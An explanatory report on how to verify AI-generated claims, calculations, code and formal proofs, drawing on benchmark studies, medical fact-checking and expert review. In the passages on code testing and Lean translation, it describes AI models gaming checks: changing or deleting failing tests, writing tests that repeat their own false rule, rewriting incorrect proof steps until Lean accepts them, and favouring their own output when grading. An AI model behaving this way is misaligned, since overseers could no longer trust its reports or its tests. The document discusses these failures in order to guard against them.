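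Excessive caution is the safer fault if a person reviews the claims the checker leaves undecided. It becomes dangerous if busy staff learn to treat "not enough evidence" as a technicality and approve those claims without checking them. The organization therefore has to decide in advance who will review them, and should expect many of them to be correct.

One compromise is to search the web only when the supplied source leaves doubt. Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, split a claim into short facts and have MiniCheck estimate the probability that the source supports each one. They treat a probability of at least 0.80 as support and 0.25 or less as refutation. For anything in between, the program searches trusted sites, such as PubMed and the FDA's, and runs MiniCheck again. On 300 biomedical claims, this raised F1 from 62.0 to 66.7. The lower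 threshold is questionable, because a low probability of support may only mean that the source does not discuss the fact.

Results from Vinod and Erk's program also show that verdicts on separate facts are hard to combine. A language model normally weighs them and decides whether the whole claim holds. Replacing this step with a simple majority vote lowered the F1 score from 66.7 to 52.1. One likely reason is that a majority vote accepts a claim with four true parts and one false part, even though the claim as a whole is false.

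### Mistakes in the answer keys

These scores depend on human labels, some of which are wrong. Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 test examples. Four language models judged every example. When a model disagreed with the label, other models reviewed its reasoning. The 344 examples where the reasoning passed this review went to human annotators.

The annotators decided that 117 of these examples (6.7% of the whole set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was wrong in only 68. One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 can be reported as "1,000".

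Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth as three larger models moved ahead of it. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original test sets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. They also did not inspect every example, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with.

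Huang and colleagues found similar problems when they ran DeepFact-Eval on older test sets. In one set, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labeled true. The study behind that label found no convincing link for common variants but reported that a rare mutation was more frequent among patients. In another set, the statement that computing with an abacus does not need large amounts of energy is labeled false.

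Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, from 84.6% to 94.7% after reviewing cases where the program disagreed with the dataset's labels. The higher figure is weakly supported, because specialists could settle only 10 of the 17 hardest disagreements, siding with the program in 4, and the estimate assumes the same proportion for the other 7. Such a review can also only raise the score, because nobody looks for claims that the program and the label both got wrong.

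A difference of two or three points between checkers on a public test may therefore mean very little to a buyer. Testing the checkers on a sample of the buyer's own documents is more informative, as long as someone rereads the source whenever a checker disagrees with the label.

### Checking medical answers fact by fact

Public tests often contain many wrong claims, but a good medical answer may contain one error among dozens of correct facts. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a checker finds such errors. The system uses GPT-4o to write an answer from medical guidelines and split it into facts, usually about seven. For each fact, it retrieves seven guideline passages and decides whether the fact is true. It rewrites false facts, checks them again up to three times and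 then corrects the answer.

Medical experts reviewed the results on four sets of questions:

| Questions | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumor board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

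The researchers tuned their prompts on the questions in the first row, so the other three rows better indicate how the checker would perform on new work. In those rows, it missed about half of the false facts. Only a few percent of the facts were wrong, so each detection rate is based on a small number of errors. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract is for a different model, Google's MedGemma, on the tuning questions. On the tumor board cases, GPT-4o caught 25% of the hallucinations.

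Including four worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised the share of false facts the checker caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of its flags that were right from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues preferred the prompt with examples because a missed error in a medical answer is worse than an unnecessary flag. A user can make the same choice by changing the prompt, without changing the model.

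Automatic correction can introduce errors. In the tumor board cases, when the system wrongly flagged a correct fact, it replaced the fact with a false one 17% of the time. A program that only flags a fact and shows the guideline passage leaves any correction to the doctor. It also saves the doctor some searching, because GPT-4o's first choice of supporting passage was right 75% of the time in one test.

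Fact-checking helped the newer models less than the smallest one. On AMEGA, a test of adherence to medical guidelines, it added 1.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and 1.2 to Gemini 3.5 Flash's, compared with 4.4 for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The process used about ten times as much text as writing the answer alone.

### When a second model helps

If one checker misses half of the errors, it is tempting to add another. How much that helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose each checker misses a share *m* of the wrong claims, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Then:

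share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same errors. In the orthodontic audit, the models' agreement on clinical errors was 0.83. The audit tested models writing answers, but if checkers overlapped as much, adding a second would only reduce the missed errors from 20% to about 17%.

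These figures apply when a flag from either checker is enough to stop a claim, a rule that also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and these mistakes are independent, the two together wrongly flag 19%.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that requiring a second model to agree with Qwen3 made the verdicts less accurate overall. The second model was older and smaller, and compared a claim with one sentence at a time. A verdict of "support" or "contradict" stood only if both models gave it, and every disagreement became "not enough evidence". The rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The share of supported claims that passed fell from 63% to 49%, while the share of "support" verdicts that were right stayed at 94%.

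The older model was only 37% accurate on its own, but when it and Qwen3 gave the same verdict, that verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 alone. The two models agreed on only 31% of the claims, so a reviewer could read those last but would still have most of the claims to read first.

Asking the same model to check a fact several times adds little. Vladika and colleagues combined repeated GPT-4o verdicts on each fact and found no significant gain. The combined verdicts caught slightly fewer false facts than a single verdict did.

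A second checker is more useful if it finds evidence that the first one lacked. Huang and colleagues had three checking agents review one another's verdicts and reasons on claims with known answers. In every pairing, the verdicts were more accurate after review. A weaker agent reviewing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that the available evidence mattered more than the reviewer's ability to weigh it. Two cheap checkers that search different databases may therefore be a better choice than two expensive ones that read the same five snippets.

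### Juries of models

A test for omissions showed the clearest measured gain from combining models. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) had senior doctors choose, for each patient, three facts that the discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether a model-written summary included each fact. The researchers compared the vote with the majority verdict of seven physicians on 60 summaries for 30 patients.

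The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The jury scored 0.81 on summaries written with GPT-4o and 0.75 on those written with DeepSeek-R1, and no single model did as well. On the GPT-4o summaries, a physician's agreement with the other six averaged 0.67. A cheaper jury of three models also met the researchers' standard for being no worse than one physician.

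The evidence behind those figures is limited. With 90 facts per set of summaries, the jury's advantage over a physician on the GPT-4o summaries could be anywhere from −1 to 29 points on a 100-point scale. On the DeepSeek summaries, the estimated advantage was 2 points, with a range from −11 to 15. All the patients came from one hospital department. The physicians also judged only whether a fact was present, so the study did not validate the jury's verdicts on contradictions in the same way.

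The jury's task was easier than an open search for errors because a doctor had already listed what to look for. A jury checking the apixaban answer could catch the missing itraconazole warning only if someone had put that warning on the list, and a doctor who did not know about the interaction would not have done so. The method therefore works best for routine documents whose essential contents are known in advance.

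It can also expose problems that a search for false statements would miss. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt included only 48% of the listed facts. A process that added the notes one at a time raised this to 65%. The jury also flagged a summary that said a patient had started apixaban but omitted that the patient had switched from another blood thinner, which the next doctor would need to know.

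### Models that check their own answers

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask the same chatbot whether it was right. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, tried this with a question from an imagined patient who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o wrote an answer, and then GPT-4o, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and three pharmacists checked it.

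Both models found 13 claims and rated all of them true. The pharmacists found 16 and rated three as only mostly true. They thought the answer understated the importance of folic acid, and they wanted the patient to stop the drug at once. The answer gave conflicting advice on when to stop, after a positive pregnancy test in one part and immediately in the conclusion. Ryan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for contradictions, but it did not find this one.

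OpenBioLLM-70B also passed the understated advice, so switching models did not help here. On 20 separate statements about drugs, however, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the pharmacists' in all 20 cases and OpenBioLLM-70B's in 19. Those statements were short and had a definite answer, such as whether a drug treats a given condition. The longer answer had problems with emphasis and consistency, which are easy to miss when checking one claim at a time. Because this was a single answer, it can't show how common such failures are.

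A model may also favor its own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. This finding is about judging quality, not checking facts, so it does not measure how many extra errors a model passes in its own text. It is still a good reason not to rely solely on the model that wrote a high-risk answer to check it, and to be wary of studies in which a model grades itself, as GPT-4o did with the nursing notes in Taiwan.

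The user should also run this kind of check in a new conversation containing only the claim and a primary source, so that the model's earlier answer does not influence it. For the apixaban answer, the user could paste in the dosing section of the FDA label and ask whether it supports a dose reduction "only when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min". The checker should quote the sentence its verdict depends on, so that a person can check it against the label.

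## Checking calculations, code and proofs by running them

People and language models can both misread a source when they check a claim against it. A computer can check calculations, programs and formal proofs by running them again, which gives a result that does not depend on anyone's reading. This shows whether the result follows from the inputs and rules, but someone still has to check that the inputs and rules are the right ones.

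### Recomputing the apixaban answer

A recomputation works best if the checker does not start from the model's working. The checker takes the inputs from the question or the patient's record, finds the formula in a reliable source, calculates the result and only then looks at the model's figure. For the patient in the apixaban example, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives:

(140 − 82) × 58 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.6) = 2,859.4 / 115.2 = 24.8 mL/min

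The model's figure was 35. Finding the cause of such a difference is useful because the same mistake may affect other numbers. Entering the patient's age (82) in place of her weight (58 kg) gives 35.1, so a checker would look for that mix-up in the rest of the answer.

Working backward is a quick second check. At her age and weight, a clearance of 35 would require a creatinine of 1.13 mg/dL, but hers is 1.6.

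The checker should also see how close the result is to any threshold that matters. She would have to weigh about 70 kg for her clearance to reach 30 mL/min, so a small weighing error wouldn't bring her to that threshold. But she would reach the Australian limit of 25 mL/min at 58.4 kg. Her creatinine is also rounded, and a true value between 1.55 and 1.65 mg/dL corresponds to a clearance between 25.6 and 24.1 mL/min, a range that includes the Australian limit. Calculating to more decimal places can't show which side of the limit she is on, but a more precise blood test might.

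Correct arithmetic would have given this patient the right dose only by coincidence, because the current FDA label goes by age, weight and creatinine instead of clearance. Other patients show the difference between the two rules:

| Patient with atrial fibrillation | Clearance | Dose under the model's rule | Dose under the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 82, 58 kg, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL | 24.8 mL/min | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
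| The same woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL | 33.1 mL/min | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Man of 70, 75 kg, creatinine 2.6 mg/dL | 28.0 mL/min | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |

The second patient would get twice the recommended dose and the third would get half. The table does not account for other drugs, and recalculating the doses would not reveal the missing warning about itraconazole, because neither rule includes it.

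### Units, rough size and special cases

A checker who can't repeat a whole calculation can still test whether the result is possible, and units are a good place to start. US laboratories usually report creatinine in mg/dL, but many other countries use µmol/L. Pfizer's European-format label for apixaban gives the creatinine threshold in both units, as 1.5 mg/dL or 133 µmol/L. The Australian label, *Eliquis PI*, gives it only in µmol/L.

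The patient's creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL is about 141 µmol/L. Entering 141 in the formula above would give a clearance of 0.28 mL/min, which is low enough for any doctor to notice. A program that compared 1.6 with the threshold of 133 would make a less visible mistake, because it would treat her creatinine as normal and still return an ordinary dose. Her dose would be correct because her age and weight are enough for the reduction, but a woman of 82 who weighed 75 kg, with the same creatinine, would get 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg.

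Engineers can test a formula in the same way. When a weight hangs from the free end of a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end only, that end sinks by:

*PL*³ / (3*EI*)

Here *P* is the load, *L* the length, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* a measure of the shape of the beam's cross-section. The units are N × m³ / (N/m² × m⁴), which simplifies to meters, as it should for a distance. If a model wrote *L*² instead of *L*³, the result would have no units, so the formula would have to be wrong.

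If the beam is 2 m long, the load is 1,000 N, *E* is 200 GPa, as for steel, and *I* is 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴, the end sinks by 1.7 mm. Someone who typed the stiffness as 200 MPa would get 1.7 m, nearly the whole length of the beam, and should notice the mistake. Another easy test is to try special cases, such as zero load, for which the beam should not sink at all.

A wrong formula can pass all of these tests. If the load hangs from the end of the beam, *PL*³ / (8*EI*) is wrong, because it applies to a load spread evenly along the beam. It still has the right units, gives zero for zero load and predicts a plausible 0.6 mm, which is far too low. Solving the problem by a second method, such as a computer simulation, can catch this. But the second method has to start from the description of the beam and its load, because a simulation that also spread the load evenly would reproduce the error.

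Substituting a single number can be enough to refute an algebraic claim. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a false proof that factors *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, the first expression equals 1 and the second equals −1. Substituting 1 or −1 would miss the error, because both expressions equal 0 at those values.

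### When the reference answer is wrong

Current models are very good at long calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The agents were models that could use tools, for example to run their own programs. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers graded only the final answers. They put specific values into the questions so that they could compare numbers, because two correct formulas can look very different.

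With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Each agent attempted each problem once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the expert's corrected solution.

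A mismatch with a reference answer is therefore a reason to examine both answers. The quickest way is often to find the first step where the two derivations differ. Matching answers can also be wrong, for example if the expert and the model both used a formula with the same misprint, and reviewing only mismatches would miss this. A wrong reference answer, like a wrong label in a fact-checking benchmark, makes a good checker look inaccurate. Before an organization uses a calculation as a known-answer claim, two people should work it out separately.

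Some questions have more than one right answer because they do not fully specify which conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues found two such questions in their set after the final runs, and they adjusted the answer key to accept the agents' choices.

Repeating an agent's arithmetic would not reveal that it had used the wrong formula or starting values. For a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper, although the question gave different ones. A checker should first compare the inputs with the question and confirm that the formula applies. The early steps in a chain of calculations deserve the most attention. GLM made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems, and it carried through the rest.

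### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human proofs skip obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every one. Lean's acceptance of a complete proof is a far stronger guarantee than a language model's approval, because it means the formal statement follows from the underlying axioms, or basic assumptions.

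The guarantee depends on a few conditions that a Lean user can check. The code must not contain "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof, or add its own axioms. Someone other than the producer should also run it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean expert describes doing this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had 13 million lines, and his own computer ran out of memory, so he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He also kept the code isolated from his files, since AI-generated code could in theory delete them. Lean itself can have faults, and the same post mentions a past bug in its soundness (its ability to reject invalid proofs).

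The biggest gap is between the formal statement and the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version that looks right but is false, because it uses "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's final statement, which avoids the problem by requiring all three numbers to be greater than zero.

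Nobody could have proved the false version, so someone would have noticed that mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem doesn't apply to any number, but Lean will still accept a proof of it.

Reading the statement of a formally proved theorem can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra known for its long proof. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right.

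The result "checked in Lean" can also differ from the one in the headline. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with such code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. A news report describing all 290 theorems as machine-checked would contain a content failure, although every file exists.

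### How often translation changes the meaning

*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) separates the requirement that a formal proof represent the original theorem from the requirement that it track the steps of the original argument. Someone who relies only on the theorem needs the first, while someone who wants to reuse a method or an intermediate result from the original paper needs both.

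*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured the first requirement on 227 university-level statements. An AI agent with access to Lean translated 87.2% of them into code that Lean accepted as well formed. Two language models from different families judged the translations faithful for 57.7% of the 227 statements. People reviewed every translation that the models had rejected and confirmed errors for 23.8% of the 227. So at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning.

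Most of the agent's improvement in getting code accepted came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. Newer models do much better. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts.

The same problem occurs in formalizations of whole textbooks. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare Lean statements with the originals in three AI-written projects. The model judged that the meaning differed in 18% of statements in a project on algebraic combinatorics, 25% in one on analysis and 42% in the researchers' own project on numerical analysis, a subject that Lean's main library barely covers. The 25% is the least reliable figure, because that comparison relied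 almost entirely on descriptions written by the project's AI system. Two of the researchers rechecked 20 verdicts on their own project. They agreed with all 10 verdicts of "faithful" and 8 of the 10 verdicts of "different", so 42% is probably a little high.

Many of the differences weakened the theorem. Some Lean versions covered only part of a definition or added conditions not in the textbook. In one case, the textbook stated a result for matrices of any size, but the Lean code proved it only for sizes 1 to 7, so an engineer working with an 8 × 8 matrix could not rely on the proof.

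*LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not accept the step as written, so the system corrected it until Lean did. A checker that relied only on Lean's result would therefore pass the student's incorrect step.

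Bastounis and colleagues saw the same thing with the false factorization above. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean code, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem, which was true, but did not test the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. They accept that Lean has confirmed the main theorem, and do not claim that the lemma is false, but anyone who wants to use the lemma has to check it separately. Asher found similar differences between Anthropic's Fermat proof and the papers behind it, although none that he investigated revealed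 a mathematical error.

One remedy is to have a second person write the formal statement without seeing the first version. In a discussion of *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a post about an AI-generated proof, one participant had already formalized the same conjecture independently. A short piece of extra code then derived that version from the AI's proof. A translation error is less likely to appear in both versions than in one, though both people can still misunderstand the original claim in the same way.

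### Two proofs that people still had to interpret

A correct theorem can lead to false claims about its consequences. On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Under the theorem, some bit must have a substantial influence on the value, however many bits there are. Combined with an earlier argument, this means that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

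*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Physical Superintelligence, 2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof and that four specialists then at Stanford read it and sent comments. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, so he gives these two facts as his reasons for believing it.

Within days, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson points out that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, because that algorithm relies on a regular pattern in the data. Checking the proof in Lean could not have exposed the false claim, because the claim was never part of the formal statement.

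The same month, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post, notes that the papers' accompanying Lean proofs do not cover every published claim. The main result is a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly with a size parameter *n* than researchers had thought possible.

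That sounds like a broken encryption standard, so a panel of cryptographers assessed it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and increase security in another way. At that size, the new attack is far slower than the best earlier ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards. A quantum computer could break the older systems with much less effort, so someone who misread the theorem and delayed the move would be less safe.

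### Checking text against formal rules

Companies also sell tools that apply formal logic to ordinary text, such as Automated Reasoning checks from Amazon's cloud division. In Amazon's tool, a language model first turns a policy document, such as a company's rules on sick leave, into logical rules, which a person should review. When a chatbot answers a question, a model translates the answer into the same logical form, and a separate program checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules.

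For apixaban, the rule would set the dose at 2.5 mg if at least two of the three conditions hold. Given the patient's age, weight and creatinine, the tool should flag "5 mg twice daily" every time, however convincing the explanation is.

The logic in the middle is exact, but the translations at both ends can be wrong, as in mathematics. If the model turned "80 or older" into "over 80", the rule would fail only for patients who are exactly 80, which a reviewer could easily miss. The tool would also not flag itraconazole unless someone had included the interaction. Policies are often vaguer than theorems, with words such as "reasonable" and "promptly", so a company should test such a tool on answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

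### Running code and what tests miss

Before running code from a model, a programmer should check that the packages it uses exist, since even models with web search sometimes invent them. The programmer can look them up in the language's official registry, such as PyPI for Python, but an attacker may have registered an invented name there. It is safer to copy the package name from the documentation of the project the programmer wants. The code should then run in an isolated environment where it can't damage anything.

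The next check is whether each function exists in the installed version of its library and accepts the options the code uses. Python usually reports a missing function only when it reaches the line that calls it. A call to an invented function in rarely used code, such as the code that handles a lost network connection, can therefore go unnoticed for months. Tools that analyze code without running it can find many of these calls.

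Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Suppose a model writes a dose calculator based on its false rule about creatinine clearance. A test on the woman in the apixaban example would pass, because the calculator would compute 24.8 mL/min and return the expected 2.5 mg. A test on the same woman with a creatinine of 1.2 would fail and show that the rule is wrong.

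Each of the three conditions on the label can be true or false, so eight tests can cover every combination, four of which call for the lower dose. Three more tests should use boundary values, one with an age of exactly 80, one with a weight of exactly 60 kg and one with a creatinine of exactly 1.5, each with just one other condition met, because programmers often confuse "at least" with "more than". Few real programs are simple enough to test this completely. Even if 300 randomly chosen tests all pass, a program could still fail on about 1% of similar inputs.

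The expected results can also be wrong. If the same model writes both the calculator and the tests, it may use the same false rule in both, and every test will pass. The expected doses should be taken from the label, preferably by someone who has not seen the code. The programmer should also check that the model did not change a test to make it pass or delete one that failed.

Ordinary tests also miss problems that do not affect the output of a single run. A calculator can return the right dose and still expose patients' records to anyone on the network, or mix up two patients when two doctors use it at the same time. It can also become wrong without any change to the code. If the FDA revised the dosing rule, a calculator built on the old label would still pass all its old tests.

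## What experts catch and miss

Running code can't verify a claim about what a court decided or what a body of research shows, so the final judgment on such claims usually falls to someone who knows the field. When Huang and colleagues had specialists check research reports on their own subjects, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Their score rose to 90.9% after they weighed the verdicts and evidence of automated checkers. But in several experiments, doctors gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong suggestion from a model.

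### Specialists checking reports on their own subjects

The specialists were PhD students, and their verdicts became the labels in DeepFact-Bench, the set of claims Huang and colleagues used to test automated checkers. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they had published on as first author. AI research agents wrote reports answering the questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The study covered 15 of these reports, so only about five students took part.

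The researchers picked about 40 claims per report. They favored claims that mattered most to the report's argument and claims that an automated checker had doubted. Close to a quarter of the items the students received, 143 in all, were known-answer claims. Most were the 120 planted errors, real sentences that the researchers had altered. For example:

- One swapped the two papers credited with findings about antibiotic resistance in soil.
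- One changed the share of soil bacteria that carry a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300.
- One turned persistence from one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores into the main factor.

The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against their sources. The students knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

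Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims correctly (61%). They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim, because most of the claims were false. Their score implies that they accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they wrongly rejected.

Most of these mistakes were oversights, not differences of opinion. When the researchers later revealed which claims had known answers and how those claims were made, the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Yet the students had reported high confidence in their original judgments.

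### Auditing a checker's verdict and evidence

The students then did three rounds of auditing. In each round, a program judged the claims, and the students reviewed those where its verdict differed from the current one. They compared the program's reasons with the existing ones and kept whichever had the better evidence. The researchers warned them that the program and their own earlier verdicts could both be wrong, but did not tell them how accurate the program was.

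The first program was a general research agent running on GPT-4.1, the second was DeepFact-Eval on the same model, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The students' score on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4% in the first round, 85.3% in the second, and 90.9% in the third. The table breaks down the first round.

| Student alone | Program | Student after the audit | Share of known-answer claims |
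|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The program corrected the students on 32 claims and misled them on 4. Alone, it judged 72.7% of the claims correctly, and the students and the program did better together than either did alone. But the students corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the program had both got wrong. An auditor who chooses between two verdicts needs at least one of them to be right, so further improvement depended on a better checker finding new evidence.

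The final score of 90.9% is harder to interpret than the first one. By the last round, the students had seen some claims four times and had read three programs' reasons. No comparison group took a second look without a program's help, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the extra time. There were few students, and most of the test claims contained planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Errors were also far more common among the known-answer claims than among the other claims in the test set, 27% of which lacked support, and reviewers who rarely meet errors may be less alert.

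Huang and colleagues also estimated that the final score would have been 85.3% if the students had reviewed a random half of the disagreements in each round, and 89.5% if they had reviewed a random three quarters. An organization short of expert time could therefore leave some disagreements about minor claims unreviewed with little loss of accuracy.

### How long experts take

DeepFact-Bench also includes 323 computer science claims that the researchers' own team checked. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. Other projects needed less time per claim because the task was narrower. One of them tested VeriFact, a program that compares hospital summaries with patients' records. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports how long three clinicians took to make the same comparisons by hand.

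| Task | Claims | Expert hours | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a cited paper supports a claim (HalluHard) | About 120 | About 10 | 5 |
| Compare a statement with a patient's record (VeriFact, three clinicians) | 13,290 | 1,618 | 7 |
| Judge a claim against the research literature, then audit it (DeepFact-Bench) | 944 | Over 400 | 25 |

These are averages, and a single difficult claim in a research report can take hours. The outside students earned about $30 an hour. At that rate, a DeepFact-Bench claim cost about $13 to check, compared with $1.16 for DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1. Doctors, lawyers and engineers usually charge far more.

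Audits take much less time than the first check. On the 621 claims in the test set, the first round took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits took the rest. The number of claims to review fell from 361 in the first audit to 182 in the last. By then, each claim took about 30% as long as in the first round, because the students already knew the reports and the evidence.

### Narrow expertise and disagreement

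An expert in a neighboring specialty may be a poor substitute for the right one. Before the main study, Huang and colleagues had team members check reports about language models. People who specialized in training models by trial and error were slower and made more mistakes on a report about models that look up documents, and the reverse was also true. Expertise went out of date when someone moved to a new topic. The researchers chose current PhD students for the main study partly because senior academics had often been less familiar with fine details.

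A cardiologist may be the wrong person to check a claim about dosing in kidney failure, and an expert on contracts may miss an exception in patent law. If a review form lists the reviewer only as a "doctor" or "lawyer", readers can infer little about whether that person could have spotted the error.

Adding a second expert didn't reliably solve the problem. In the same early trial, second reviewers with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

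Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. The two students in HalluHard's validation agreed on 92.5% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. In the VeriFact study, clinicians agreed on 88.5% of short claims from model-written summaries but only 66.6% of sentences from summaries written by people. Whole sentences often contain several facts, and doctors sometimes mention things that aren't in the record. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, three experts rated 1,080 model-written answers to patients' questions on qualities such as accuracy, missing content and possible harm. All three gave the same rating 66.3% of the time, and at least two agreed 95.8% of the time.

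Experts also sometimes change their own verdicts. When Huang's students judged claims again about a month later, with all the programs' verdicts in view, they gave the same verdict as before 92.7% of the time.

Huang and colleagues found doubtful labels in older test sets, including some that experts had given with confidence. They ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 statements from one set, ExpertQA, that experts had marked as definitely correct or definitely incorrect. The program's verdict differed from the experts' label on 90 of them. Other experts then rechecked 30 of the disputed statements without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the program on 28. One statement labeled correct was that an in-memory database doesn't store data on disk, but many do. The second group of experts could use language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the program. Many of the disputes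 were also hard to settle because the original labels came without reasons.

### Automation bias

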